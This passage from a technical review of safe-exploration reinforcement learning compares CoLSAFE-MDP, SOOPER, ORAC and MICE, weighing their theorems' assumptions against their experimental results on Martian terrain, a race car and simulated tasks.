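Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. They compared it with SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm that uses Gaussian processes.

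| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time to explore | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time in the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states, compared with 674. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be the number of distinct safe cells. This makes the claim that the algorithm finds nearly three times as many safe states doubtful. The time saving is more convincing, because it follows from how the estimator works. In exchange, CoLSAFE-MDP needs more steps to expand its safe set.

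The safety proof holds only if L is large enough. The Martian test reused L = 0.08 from the artificial grid. At that value, a 29-degree slope can rise to at most about 32 degrees in the next cell, but real crater terrain may change more sharply. A run without violations does not show that L was large enough.

### SOOPER: certifying only the prior policy

A race car or a walking robot has continuous states and actions, and nobody knows its exact dynamics. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, handles such systems by continually checking cost against the budget.

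That estimate assumes the program takes one new action and then follows its safe *prior policy*, which serves as the baseline. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the new action followed by the prior policy would cost at most 5, the program may take it, because the prior could still finish the episode within budget. If the cost so far later rises to 6 and the estimate for the rest is 4.5, the program switches to the prior. It never has to certify the new policy as a whole, so that policy can be as complicated as a neural network.

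The next state is f(s, a) plus noise, where f is unknown. The worst model within the confidence band is too hard to compute, so SOOPER simulates the prior policy in its average model and adds a penalty proportional to the model uncertainty σ(s, a) to the cost of each step. The theorem sets the penalty high enough to cover every model in the band, which can make it very large. With γ = 0.99, a state of four numbers, β = 2, a noise level of 0.1 and costs and kernel values of at most 1, each unit of model uncertainty adds 5,940 to the cost.

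The program trains its new policy in the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated episode ends when the safety check would switch to the prior policy, and the new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the check when avoiding it yields more reward. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states. As in OptPess-LP, this bonus must be large enough to make the policy visit states that seem to offer little reward but would help the program certify better policies.

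#### What the theorems assume

SOOPER keeps the expected discounted cost of every episode within budget, with probability at least 1 − δ, under the following assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, independent at each step and with the same variance throughout.
- The dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty change at limited rates, and the program knows the limits.
- The function f is smooth in the sense of a known kernel, with a known limit on its complexity.
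- The prior policy is safe in every model consistent with the initial knowledge, and from every state its expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The last assumption is strong because it covers states that the prior would never reach on its own. For example, an old heating timer that is safe on a normal day may perform badly if it takes over after an experiment has left the house cold.

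The regret over N episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ, the *maximal information gain*, measures how much the program can learn about f from its data, which amount to about N log N steps. The paper calls this bound sublinear, but that is true only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). For 10,000 episodes, N^(1/7) is about 3.7. Even for a linear function of one variable with a noise variance of 1, the information gain from 10,000 measurements can reach 4.6. For smooth kernels Γ grows logarithmically, so the average loss does go to zero eventually. For rougher functions, Γ may grow too fast for the bound to guarantee any progress.

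#### Results on simulated robots and a real car

The main experiments covered five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. The prior policies came from simulators with slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks, and in each its reward was about equal to or higher than that of any other method that did so.

The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with the policy selecting 60 actions a second. Over five seeds, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the reward of the prior policy and satisfied the safety constraint throughout training. In another version, the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

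Two further experiments test the assumptions. In the first, random disturbances of up to 0.25 on controls that range from −1 to 1 caused no violations, although this noise is neither Gaussian nor added to the next state. The second shows that a good prior policy helps with exploration as well as safety. In a navigation task with a smaller target than the prior was trained for, a version that learned its new policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, while one that started from the prior succeeded.

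### When the width comes from neural networks

In these experiments, SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. It uses the standard deviation of their predictions as σ. The predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little, so their standard deviation is a plausible measure of uncertainty.

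The standard deviation of an ensemble measures only how far the networks' predictions are from each other, not from the true value. Suppose five networks predict a daily discomfort of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.06. If their training data included no cold snaps, the true value during one could be 3.5, more than 20 standard deviations away. Checking the predictions against new data can reveal that the intervals are too narrow, but only for situations that the data include.

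The proof of SOOPER's guarantee assumes that the band contains the true dynamics. The rest of the proof holds under that assumption, but nobody has proved the assumption for SOOPER's networks. The evidence for safety on the race car therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

### Should exploration assume that costs are low or high?

Many algorithms that use neural networks train a *critic*, a network that estimates the total future cost directly, without a learned model. Two studies of such critics seem to lead to opposite advice.

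*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows that too much caution can keep a program from finding a safe policy. In the paper's maze, a short path costs 2 on most days but 20 when a guard is present, and a long path always costs 4. The average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes must not exceed 5, so only the long path is acceptable. With a guard on 15 per cent of days, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so it would meet the same limit on expected cost.

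WCSAC, an existing algorithm for limits of this kind, often took neither path. The researchers attribute this to its overestimating the cost of the long path. Their own algorithm, ORAC, trains between two and five cost critics and explores with the favourable bound,

average of the critics − β × their standard deviation,

together with an optimistic estimate of reward. This is the same combination as in OptCMDP, except that the widths come from an ensemble. They ran each algorithm ten times.

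| Test | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, guard on 15% of days: runs that found the long path | 60% | 100% |
| Maze, guard on 10% of days: runs that found the long path | 30% | 80% |
| Robot pressing buttons, limit 10: average cost of the worst half | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Same robot, stricter version: average cost of the worst quarter | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Building with power cuts, limit 720: average cost of the worst 5% | 700 | 703 |
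| Same building: reward | −1,418 | −1,299 |

The improvement was clear in the maze. In the robot tests, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and both algorithms exceeded the stricter limit. In the building, the setting closest to the thermostat, ORAC earned more reward at almost the same cost. It also reduced the share of time outside the comfort range during power cuts from 70 to 65 per cent.

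*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports that critics tend to underestimate cost. In two standard algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, the critics' estimates were consistently lower than the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy.

The bias arises because the program selects actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions both cost 3, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 2 in three cases out of four and 4 in the fourth, so it averages 2.5. The critic then uses the lower estimate to calculate the cost of earlier steps, which spreads the error to those steps.

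The paper's remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states in memory and adds an extra cost when the current state resembles them. It adjusts this extra cost according to the measured bias. In eight simulated tasks, with six seeds each, MICE reduced violations while earning rewards similar to those of the other methods. Adding a fixed amount to every cost did not work as well. Rewards fell, and adding 5 caused more violations than adding 3. Unless someone fills the memory from earlier records, it stays empty until the program visits unsafe states.

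The proof that MICE's cost estimates converge applies only to a finite MDP where a lookup table stores the estimates and the program tries every action in every state infinitely often. It does not cover the neural networks used in the experiments or rule out violations during learning.

The two findings are compatible. As with the tabular intervals, an overestimated cost tends to go uncorrected, while an underestimated one may lead the program to break the limit. ORAC risks breaking the limit, and McCarthy and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safe exploration. Their tables give the costs of the finished policies, not how often the program broke the limit while exploring. If ORAC's critics have the bias that MICE corrects, subtracting a multiple of their disagreement would lower the cost estimates further.
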